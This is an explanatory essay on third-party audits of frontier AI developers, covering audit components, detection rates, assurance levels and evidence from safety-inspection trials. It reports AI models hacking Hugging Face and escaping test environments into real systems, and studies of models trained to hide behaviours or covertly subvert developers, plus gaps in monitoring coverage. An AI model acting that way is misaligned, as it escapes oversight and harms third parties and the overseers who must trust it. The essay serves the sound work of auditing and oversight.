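# What makes third-party audits of frontier AI developers effective: stated purpose and auditor competence

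## What is a third-party audit of a frontier AI developer?

A third-party audit is a systematic examination in which an outside party compares an organisation's claims or practices with stated criteria and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. The organisation being examined is called the auditee. Outside auditors and testing laboratories already do this kind of work on company accounts, food and household appliances. A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI systems at or near the best current performance; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best, so a company that stops improving its systems can cease to be a frontier developer.

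Auditing frontier AI developers was a specialist interest until the summer of 2026. Then OpenAI's internal agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered other organisations' real systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts these events. By the end of September, both companies had promised to let outside assessors work inside them, six companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on outside auditing and other safety steps, and legislators in the European Union and some American states had passed laws on frontier developers.

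### Audit, evaluation, verification and assessment

People in the field use "auditor" and "evaluator" loosely. The companies that signed the accord quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which seems to treat the two as interchangeable.

Brundage and colleagues distinguish audits from verification, evaluation and assessment. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. For example, an outsider might check a company's figure for how much computing power it used to train a model. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, such as giving a model a hundred hacking problems and counting how many it solves. It doesn't require the company to have claimed anything. Assessment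 covers verification, evaluation or both, whether rigorous or informal. An audit is narrower than an assessment. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the standards that apply to it. Assurance is the degree of confidence that the audit's conclusion justifies.

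A university team that gets a chatbot to misbehave through the public website and writes up the result has made an assessment. It may be valuable, but it can't show readers whether the company keeps its promises.

Under the proposal, frontier AI auditing must include both verification and evaluation. Verification alone would reward vagueness, since a company could pass by claiming only that "we thought about safety before deploying this system". The definition also requires deep, secure access to non-public information. By that definition, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist in December 2025, although the same paper counts a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, among the first audits to reach the lowest of its four levels of assurance. Some of the paper's co-authors work at METR and other organisations that supply such assessments, so this verdict is not disinterested. Requiring deep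 access also excludes audits with little access by definition, when it would be useful to know how much they can achieve. A looser definition, which includes any systematic comparison of claims with criteria by an outsider, keeps that question open.

### Testing a model and auditing the company that runs it

Most outside work so far has been model testing, in which evaluators give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, either to find out what it can do or to catch troublesome behaviour. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. These included METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete and a virology test from the nonprofit SecureBio. If tests show that a model is good at hacking, its developer can make it refuse certain requests from the general public or postpone the release.

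If a developer claims to monitor all internal use of its models, someone has to examine the company to check the claim. Questioning the model would not show whether it is true, because the claim concerns what the company's staff and software run, on which machines, and who looks at the records.

Brundage and colleagues warn more generally of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the component examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. A developer keeps many models at once, including unreleased research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so an accurate report on the flagship can miss a riskier system. Configurations also change over time, and the same model behaves differently once an engineer gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm inside an agent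 that chains together dozens of steps, while a model with worrying tendencies may pose little risk behind strong controls. A company can also defend its public product well but poorly guard its model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run without the public safeguards.

Their remedy is to examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who decides what and under which incentives. Hardware is the least obvious of these, but it matters because training runs and internal deployments use chips even when the company has not announced them. A developer that cannot account for its computing power either does not know what it is running or does not want to disclose it.

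The paper argues from plausible cases and does not count how often a clean model test has misled anyone. Examining a whole company is also harder to do precisely than testing one model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a single model to a system to many interacting agents adds sources of variance to the result ("It's a mess"). Still, the wider examination addresses the right question, and a narrower one could not check the monitoring claim.

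### The parts of an audit

Any audit has a claim, a criterion, evidence, a conclusion and a reader. For example, a developer might bring in an auditor to check its statement about monitoring.

As worded, the claim is too vague to check. "Internal use" might mean only engineers typing into a chat window, or it might also include agents that run overnight unsupervised, models still in training, and a half-finished version that one team keeps on its own servers. "Monitors" might mean that a machine stores a log, a second AI model scans the log for trouble, or a person reads what the scan flags. Unless the auditor and the company agree at the start on what both terms mean, the auditor will confirm a claim that different readers understand differently.

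The criterion is the standard against which the auditor judges the claim. It can come from the company's own policies, the regulations that apply to it, or good industry practice. A company could easily meet a lenient criterion and fail a strict one. For monitoring, a lenient criterion would require a written policy and a named person in charge. A stricter one would require logs that cover every route by which people and software can reach a model, and a still stricter one would require the monitor to raise an alarm when a model does something forbidden.

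The auditor then needs evidence. Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds, from board minutes and system logs to casual conversations with employees, and these differ greatly in what they can prove. A signed statement from management that all use is monitored only repeats the claim. A monitoring dashboard shows that the monitor covers the systems connected to it, but not whether other systems go unmonitored. Records of computing power can reveal such gaps. If the company's chips spent 1,000 hours running models internally last month and the monitoring logs account for 900, then 100 hours went unmonitored. An engineer may be able to explain the gap. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argued for interviewing employees because they "help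 you find your blind spots". To test whether the monitor detects misbehaviour, the auditor could stage some and check whether it raises an alarm.

The hardest part of the claim to verify is the word "all", because a single unmonitored route would make the claim false. To confirm it, the auditor needs a complete list of the company's systems, and that list comes from the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this the completeness problem and treats it as the central difficulty of high-assurance work.

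A conclusion consists of a finding and a statement of how far to trust it. Auditors in other industries distinguish "limited" assurance from the stronger "reasonable" assurance. For the monitoring claim, an honest conclusion might be that from March to May the logs covered three of the four routes to the models that the auditor could identify, that the auditor did not see the computing records, and that the finding lapses if the company adds a new internal tool. AI systems change within weeks, so a conclusion that doesn't include its assumptions and an expiry condition can mislead even if it was accurate when written.

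Finally, the readers of an audit use it to make decisions. The company's board must decide whether to repair the monitor, an insurer whether to cover the company, and a government department whether to buy from it. These readers need different amounts of detail, and some of it is confidential, so Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a redacted version to outsiders.

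OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with four outside assessors show the parts in a real case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the terms. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, will examine four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions:

- training did not reward it;
- demanding tests do not bring it out;
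- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. Goodfire, another of the four, will analyse the internal workings of models during training. It will publish findings too, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he has a point. The work may be just as useful, but it would give an insurer or a regulator little to rely on.

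### Safety frameworks and risk reports

An auditor can take both criteria and claims from documents that developers already publish. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a company's own policy on severe risks. It sets out which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and which safeguards it must have in place when it finds them. An auditor can use the framework as criteria, but the drawback is that the company being audited wrote it. Claims can come from a system card, which accompanies a new model and summarises its test results, often with little on how the testers reached them.

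A risk report is a more ambitious document, in which a developer assesses the risks its models pose and its safeguards against them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that might later arise under Anthropic's policy. They concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an outside review by METR (2025), which received both the redacted and unredacted drafts and so could see material withheld from the public.

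Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, is close to a list of claims to check. It describes the ways the model might do damage, estimates the strength of each factor that makes this less likely, and adds four general claims. One of these, as METR (2026) restates it, is that a model trained under Anthropic's current practices is relatively unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals". This structure lets a reviewer reject one step and still accept the overall conclusion. In the executive summary of its review, METR (2026) agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

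METR's review resembles an audit in that it has a claim, evidence, a conclusion and a public audience. Its criterion is arguably weak, because METR judged whether the evidence was clear and the reasoning sound, and another reviewer would not have to apply that standard in the same way.

### Who does the work

A handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, specialize in this work, and they were relatively little known until late summer, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how much models can do unaided, reviews risk reports and investigates incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Apollo is sending a team of six into OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit, will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and look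 for gaps in them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. SecureBio covers biology.

Commercial firms have also entered the field. One of them, Irregular, tests AI models' hacking ability. The consulting firm Accenture is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor that works inside a developer with access to some internal systems and staff. The amount of access varies widely between agreements.

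Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. They have found safety problems that developers then fixed, and they have had deeper access than most private evaluators. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough experts to do most of the auditing, and propose that private auditors do it under public supervision, as in finance. They also want a programme to accredit auditors. For now, several evaluators have voluntarily adopted the AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum operating conditions for an evaluation and includes questions about conflicts of interest.

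Miles Brundage founded AVERI, a think tank that promotes audits but does not conduct them. He told Kahn (2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*) that accounting and testing firms could start conducting them, and that the best teams would combine auditors, security testers, AI safety researchers and perhaps an academic.

### Five conditions for an audit that works

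Whoever does the work, five conditions plausibly decide whether an audit finds what is wrong.

A stated purpose is a written account of the question the audit answers, who the answer is for, and what decision it informs. For example, an auditor examining monitoring might be asked whether the board may let agents run unattended overnight, or whether the company has kept its published promise, and these questions require different work.

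Compliance and diagnostic audits differ in method. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks that the required steps, records or controls are present, and would be satisfied to find a monitoring policy and a running monitor. In a diagnostic audit, the auditor tests whether the safeguard works and traces any failure to its cause. For example, the auditor might stage a forbidden action, find that it triggers no alarm, and discover that a software update disconnected the monitor from half the company's servers six weeks earlier.

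Auditor competence is the knowledge, training and judgement an audit team needs to find defects. For example, an auditor who does not know that engineers can access a model from the command line will not think to look for unmonitored use there.

An auditor is independent if it has no financial, personal or contractual ties that could change its findings. Such ties are common in this small field. Before Accenture became an embedded evaluator, it had a joint business group with Anthropic. METR takes no payment from AI companies. But according to NPR, it has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with them, because it works with unreleased models and uses the companies' products for free.

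Access means which systems, records and people the auditor may examine, and for how long. The developer controls it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

He thinks an auditor's clear purpose and skill matter little while the auditee sets the terms. The monitoring example partly supports this, because even the best team cannot check the claim if the developer withholds the logs. But a team with every log and no ties to the company would still miss the disconnected servers if it were told only to confirm that a monitoring policy exists.

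## How can anyone tell whether an audit works?

Whether an audit has worked depends on what people wanted from it. The most obvious aim is to find defects. The detection rate, the share of serious defects present that an audit finds, measures success at this. But finding a defect doesn't fix it. If an auditor finds a disconnected monitor, the company may reconnect it that afternoon or leave the finding on a list for a year.

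Audits can also deter bad practice. If engineers know that an outsider will test the monitor in May, they may check it themselves in April. The auditor then finds nothing, even though the audit has done some good. *Inspecting teams’ and organisations’ expectations regarding external inspections in health care* reports that researchers who study these inspections call this an "anticipatory" effect.

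Finally, outsiders may want justified confidence. An insurer that reads a favourable report, for example, needs to know how often such reports are right. If they are often wrong, they create false assurance, which is confidence that the audit work does not justify.

An audit can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. A confidential audit might get every defect fixed but give the insurer nothing to rely on. Brundage and colleagues hope that frontier AI audits will improve safety, help standards develop and let people invest with more confidence, and each of these outcomes needs its own test.

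### Why counts mislead

The number of audits and the number of findings are the easiest figures to publish. The number of audits only measures activity, because a team can carry out a hundred audits and miss every defect. Counting the evaluators a company lets in has the same weakness, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests.

The number of findings is harder to interpret. If it falls from 40 to 10 in a year, the company may have repaired its safeguards or learned to hide problems, or the auditors may have become less careful. A rise is just as ambiguous. Workplace inspectors in the United States often find that a firm's injury log is incomplete and make the firm keep a better one, so recorded injuries can go up after a visit even if no more people get hurt. The economist David Levine gave Congress an example in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections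 Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). In the late 1980s the regulator fined a few large manufacturing plants millions of dollars for poor records, and the injury rates that very large plants reported more than doubled.

Counting findings also rewards an auditor who reports everything, because trivial and unconfirmed findings count too. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained statistical models to predict outcomes for stroke patients, then hid one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audited each copy three times and found the hidden flaw in 69 of 72 runs, although it was not told that any flaws had been planted. It also reported many other problems, both in these copies and in clean models. Of 1,089 reports that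 a program could check, 60% failed a test that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15% of all 1,089 described something that the check could not find in the model at all.

### How often is a clean report wrong?

The useful figure for an outsider is the share of clean reports that are wrong. Suppose auditors examine 100 claims by developers, and 20 of the claims hide a serious defect. The auditors wrongly flag 5% of the 80 sound claims, or 4, and give the other 76 clean reports. If they catch half of the 20 defective claims, the other 10 also get clean reports. 10 of the 86 clean reports, or 11.6%, are then wrong.

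| Detection rate | Defects missed | Clean reports | Share of clean reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 94 | 19.1% |
| 50% | 10 | 86 | 11.6% |
| 90% | 2 | 78 | 2.6% |

Without an audit, the insurer would expect 20% of the claims to be defective. A clean report from the weakest team lowers this only to 19.1%, and four of the team's six warnings are false. The weakest team also issues the most clean reports, so a company shopping for a favourable auditor would choose it.

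In general, if *p* is the share of claims that hide a defect, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of sound claims that the auditors wrongly flag, then

share of clean reports that are wrong = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The result depends heavily on *p*. If only 2 of the 100 claims had a hidden defect, even the weakest team's clean reports would be wrong just 1.9% of the time. So a long run of clean reports that nobody has had to withdraw is weak evidence of skill, because the auditor may simply have had sound clients.

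### The audit-risk formula

Financial auditors plan their work with a related formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves accounts that contain a serious error. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises before anyone checks. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses it, which equals one minus the detection rate.

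For the monitoring claim, suppose there is a 40% chance that the developer leaves some route to its models unmonitored, and a 50% chance that its own checks miss the gap. Multiplying these gives the 20% of claims that are defective in the example above. If the auditor also misses half of these gaps, audit risk is 10%. This is slightly lower than the insurer's 11.6% because it is a share of all 100 claims, while the insurer's figure is a share of the 86 with clean reports.

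An auditor can also use the formula to work out what share of gaps it must catch to reach a target audit risk. To bring audit risk down to 5%, detection risk must be no more than 25%, so the auditor has to catch at least three-quarters of the gaps. If the company improved its own checks until they missed only a quarter of gaps, an auditor who caught half would meet the same target.

Multiplying the three risks is only right if detection risk is the chance of missing errors that have already got past the company's checks. These errors are probably harder to find than most, so an auditor who estimates detection risk from ordinary errors will probably underestimate it. For example, if a server is missing from the company's own list, the company's checks will miss it, and so will an auditor who relies on that list. The more basic problem for AI auditors is that they have little past experience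 from which to estimate any of the three risks.

### Testing the auditors

Auditors can't tell from their own report what share of the problems they found, because they don't know what they missed. One way to estimate that share is to have a second team repeat the audit without seeing the first team's results. Inspectors of financial auditors do something similar when they re-examine finished audits.

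The overlap between the two teams' findings gives an estimate of each team's detection rate. Suppose the first team finds 10 defects and the second finds 8, of which 4 are on both lists. If the teams searched independently, the second team's 8 defects are a fair sample of all the defects. The first team found half of that sample, so its detection rate is about 50% and there are about 20 defects in total. But if both teams trained in the same place and neither thinks to check the command line, their findings will overlap more than those of independent teams would, and the estimated detection rates will be too high.

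*ReproBridge* (2026), a study of reproducing machine-learning papers with AI, includes a check by a second team. Two AI auditors, Codex and Claude, judged whether apparently successful reproductions were valid, and two people reviewed 818 of the outcomes. Codex flagged 79.5% of the outcomes that the people considered invalid, and Claude flagged 61.5%. These percentages are detection rates only if the people judged the outcomes correctly.

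Planting defects avoids this difficulty, because whoever planted them knows what the audit should find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 AI models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts, and the best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. The scoring was generous, since an attempt succeeded if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right.

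The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. On average across the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. In a separate test of human auditors, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that individuals fully identified planted flaws only 17% of the time, and that pooling several people's audits caught more.

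These figures are far below the 96% that Liu and Yang report, but their models took only 25 facts about a patient as input and had three known kinds of flaw. A script they wrote to look for these flaws found every one. A detection rate therefore applies only to the auditor and the kind of defect tested.

Planted defects may also differ from natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models in which bad behaviour develops more diffusely during training. All of these tests involve models or pieces of research, whereas an auditor of the monitoring claim has to examine a company. A board could agree to test such an audit too, for example by having one trusted engineer secretly disconnect the monitor from a harmless server before the auditors arrive.

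### Following up what happens afterwards

A detection rate doesn't show whether anyone fixes the defects. To learn that, someone has to measure the harm the audit should reduce, both before and after the audit. But it is hard to know what would have happened without the audit. As Levine pointed out to Congress, inspectors often visit a workplace because it has just had a serious accident, and injury rates usually fall after a spike whether or not an inspector comes.

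For example, when England's health-care regulator began inspecting hospitals for infection control, infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, were already falling. The decline did not speed up after the inspections began, and the health service was also trying other measures at the time. Anyone who compared only the first and last years would have credited the inspections with the fall.

Later research on English family doctors is not very encouraging either. *Association between regulator inspection and ratings on primary care prescribing*, which covers 2014 to 2019, reports no overall association between inspections and prescribing. Prescribing changed slightly after inspections, but the changes differed by the practice's rating and cancelled each other out.

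Follow-up on AI audits consists mostly of individual success stories. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an independent test of AI systems on a diverse set of faces. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) credits it with exposing hidden bias and leading to fairer systems. That is plausible, but without a comparison with similar untested companies, it's hard to know how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

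### Random assignment

Choosing at random who gets an audit gives the most reliable comparison. If the audited and unaudited groups are large enough, they differ at the start only by chance, so a later difference is probably due to the audits.

Such studies are rare. *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey, 2016) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It searched for randomised trials and other controlled studies of outside inspection in health care, and found only two qualifying studies among 3,941 records. One was the study of MRSA in England, which was not randomised, and the other was a randomised trial in 20 South African public hospitals.

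In the South African trial, half of the hospitals entered an accreditation programme, which helped them prepare and then inspected them. Their compliance with the programme's standards rose from 48% to 78%, while compliance in the other hospitals stayed at 43%. A separate research team measured eight quality indicators, including patient satisfaction, the completeness of medical records and sanitation. The median improvement was only 2.4 percentage points, and just one indicator pointed to better care in the accredited group.

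So the hospitals became much better at meeting the standards without clearly giving better care. But the trial is too weak to settle whether care improved. Only 18 hospitals remained at the end, and the two rounds of quality measurements were about nine months apart, so the researchers may have missed slower improvements. They also dropped newborn deaths and surgical wound infections from their indicators after the first round. Flodgren and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence from both studies as very low.

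*A systematic review of hospital accreditation* describes an earlier search that found 56 articles on the effects of accreditation. The vast majority were opinion surveys of staff, patients and others, and overall they reported benefits. Only one of the 56, the South African trial, met the systematic review's standard for inclusion.

The evidence on workplace safety is stronger. From 1996 to 2006, California's regulator randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces it had not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, and at the low end the falls are only about 2% and 8%. The researchers counted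 workers' compensation claims instead of entries in the firms' injury logs, which avoids the record-keeping problem. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales.

Levine described this to Congress as a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard" of evidence. Reviewers at the US Department of Labor rightly disagreed. The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator had drawn its sample, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The reviewers rated the causal evidence "moderate", but noted that injury trends in the two groups had been similar before the inspections. This makes it likely that the inspections caused at least part of the fall.

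A later study by the same three researchers used a real lottery, in which the federal regulator had randomly chosen which of its most hazardous workplaces to inspect. The study followed 13,251 of these workplaces. Selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures. The p-value was 0.07, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. In practice, inspections also didn't always follow the lottery. The regulator never inspected about a fifth of the workplaces it had selected, and it inspected 24% of the others within the next three years.

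The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that inspections reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. This doesn't directly conflict with the 3% figure, because the 9% is the effect of an actual inspection and the 3% is the effect of being selected for one. The 3% deserves more weight as evidence that the programme works at all, because the researchers committed to that analysis in advance. They also estimate that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most.

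These results are encouraging for inspections, but they concern government inspectors with the power to enforce the law. An employer can't choose its inspector or negotiate what the inspector may see. Levine suggests that a visit might improve safety because the firm corrects a violation, learns from the inspector, or becomes more alert to hazards. The study can't separate these effects, so it can't show how much of the benefit would remain if the inspector couldn't impose fines. It also doesn't measure deterrence. If the threat of inspection made uninspected firms safer too, the comparison would understate the programme's total effect.

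Researchers have most often tested AI audits by planting defects for auditors to find. They have also repeated audits on a small scale. They have randomly assigned test cases to auditors, which allows a fair comparison between auditors, but no published study appears to have randomly assigned frontier developers to be audited or left alone. There are too few frontier developers for such an experiment. Even with 818 workplaces, the California study could not rule out an effect as small as 2%.

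Randomising within a company is more realistic. An auditor could randomly choose which internal tools to examine closely this quarter. Six months later, it could stage forbidden actions in both the examined and unexamined tools and compare how often the monitors raise an alarm. If the company had fixed the examined tools, their monitors should raise it more often. Regulators or funders could also vary the terms of audits, as researchers in Gujarat, India, did when they randomly changed who chose and paid factories' pollution auditors. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent analysis of audit quality. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. That body would be well placed to run such tests because it could require auditors to take part.

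## How does a stated purpose change what an audit does?

Suppose two equally skilled teams with full access audit the same developer's monitoring. One works for the board, which must decide whether to let agents run unattended overnight. The other works for customers, who want to know whether the company is keeping its published promise. Because they are answering different questions, one team may reach a favorable conclusion and the other an unfavorable one without either having made a mistake.

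### From purpose to conclusion

An audit's purpose determines which claim the auditor should test. If the audit is for the company's board, the auditor should test whether someone would find out in time to stop an agent from doing something forbidden, even overnight, while an audit for customers should test whether the company monitors every way of accessing its models.

The auditor can work out a criterion from the claim. "In time" is too vague to test until someone decides how fast an agent could do damage and how many misses the board could accept. "Every" already implies a criterion, because it allows no exceptions. The claim and the criterion determine where the auditor has to look, what counts as evidence and who should be on the team. The table shows one possible example.

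| | For the board | For the customers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone will catch a forbidden action in time to stop it | The company monitors all internal use |
| Criterion | 95 alarms for 100 staged actions, each answered within ten minutes | No unmonitored route |
| Scope | The agents that would run overnight, and the staff on call | Every model and route, including old research versions |
| Evidence | Misbehaviour that the auditor stages at night | System lists, logs and computing records |
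| Skills | Making agents misbehave realistically | Tracing computing use through a company's network |
| Conclusion | The monitor caught 97 actions, but staff answered only 60 alarms in time | The logs account for all computing time from March to May |
| Report | Full detail, in confidence | A public summary |

In this example the company has kept its promise, but its board still shouldn't let agents run overnight. The customers' report could give false assurance to a board member who saw only that report, even though every sentence in it is true.

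A board that hires an audit team before settling on a question may get the wrong skills, such as people who can trace computing time but have never made an agent misbehave. Sometimes the auditor also has to revise the claim to fit the available evidence. If the company has deleted its logs for March, the auditor can't confirm the claim for that month, and should narrow it and tell the reader why.

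*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) divides the monitoring claim further, into six claims for outsiders to test separately. (Marius Hobbhahn is Apollo Research's chief executive.) One is that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its models internally, and another is that the monitors would detect a model that went rogue there. A developer could pass on coverage and fail on detection if its monitors covered every setting but detected very little. The paper deliberately excludes containment, such as sealed test environments that limit the damage, which is reasonable if the question is whether anyone would notice a rogue model. But a board deciding about agents that run overnight would have to ask about containment too, because an alarm doesn't help much if an agent can do its damage in seconds.

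The claim also determines when the auditor must be present. Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does embedded work itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about timing is hard to dispute. A test of the finished model can inform the decision to release it, but comes too late to show whether the model was safe to use inside the company during training.

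Different purposes can call for different studies of the same tool. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that a result at one level, such as what an agent can do in a laboratory, may not carry over to another, such as how much it helps people at work. Their example is a randomised trial by METR in which AI tools, contrary to expectations, made software developers take longer over their tasks. A firm deciding whether to buy the tools should care about that trial, while someone worried that agents will hack into companies unaided should care more about the laboratory result. If nobody states the purpose, the evaluator ends up choosing which question to answer.

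### Six purposes, and where they conflict

Outside assessors of frontier developers now work towards at least six purposes, or have proposals to do so:

- verifying what a developer claims;
- checking whether it follows its own safety policy;
- checking whether it complies with the law;
- informing a decision to release a model;
- reassuring customers, investors and insurers;
- helping the developer's own researchers.

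One team could take on the first three purposes together, as Brundage and colleagues propose, but the criteria for each will sometimes differ. For example, a company's policy might require tests for hacking ability before a public release, while a law requires them before internal use as well. The company could follow its policy fully and still break the law, so a report that it "met the applicable criteria" would be misleading unless it named those criteria.

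The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, sorts outside work differently. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's tests and reasoning. In robustness, they use their own methods to see whether the developer's conclusion still holds. In supplementation, they provide the developer with expertise or extra staff. The Forum does not cover legal compliance, and it acknowledges that its member firms often want different things from outside assessments.

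These functions lead to very different work, even on a single claim. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon, and cites the model's low score on a set of laboratory questions. To confirm the score, an assessor can ask the model the same questions. This requires the scoring rules, the exact wording of the questions and a nearly identical version of the model. The Forum's members mostly reserve such repeat tests for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. Repeating the test can expose a scoring error, but it will repeat any flaw in the test's design.

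An assessor looking for a design flaw would review the method and check whether the questions measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. This review requires documents and someone who knows both biology and test design, and it won't catch mistakes that staff made while running the test. An assessor can also check only whether the conclusion follows from the test results, since a low score on written questions may be weak evidence about a model's ability to help with practical laboratory work.

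An assessor testing robustness would write new tests and try to get around the model's safeguards as an attacker might. A biologist brought in to supplement the developer's staff might write the original questions and give no verdict. A developer could call any of this external testing, so a reader who doesn't know its purpose can't tell how much it supports the claim.

Some purposes also conflict, partly because they require audits at different times. The Forum advises reviewing test methods early, while the developer can still change them. A release decision requires a verdict on a model that is almost finished. Patricia Paskov of AVERI described the usual cycle to NPR as testing, fixes and further testing before the company decides. An insurer might want to cover a developer for a year, during which the developer could replace the model several times. An audit team with ten weeks can't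 serve all of these purposes well.

Helping a developer can also conflict with reassuring outsiders. If Goodfire's researchers find a fault in a training run and help OpenAI's engineers repair it, and a customer later asks whether the repair worked, Goodfire would be judging its own work. OpenAI partly avoids this by using several assessors. According to ITPro, METR will look at alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks.

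Engineers and customers also want different reports. A list of thirty unconfirmed suspicions might be the most useful thing an engineer could receive, but a customer could do almost nothing with it. Employees will probably talk more freely to an auditor who has come to help than to one who may report them to a regulator. An audit team that wants to do both should at least tell employees which purpose each conversation serves.

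### How sure does the reader need to be?

A statement of purpose should also specify how much confidence the decision requires. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this, which differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. This requires more access, which can include the internal workings of models, training processes, computing and governance records, and interviews with staff.

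| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What a reader can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company provides | A particular system has certain properties, if that information is right | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less of what the company states, with more access to non-public information | A broader judgement about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
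| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | A company-wide judgement with fewer conditions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that would let the company hide a serious problem | The company has not deceived the auditor in a way that matters | Not yet feasible |

To check the monitoring claim, an AAL-1 auditor might test the monitor on one model and accept the company's list of its other systems. An AAL-2 auditor might compare that list with computing records and ask engineers whether anything is missing. Both would still rely partly on the company, which could have falsified the records. An AAL-4 auditor would have to rule out possibilities such as a cluster of chips that appears in no record. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are out of reach for technical and organisational reasons, and want leading developers to take part in early trials of the methods.

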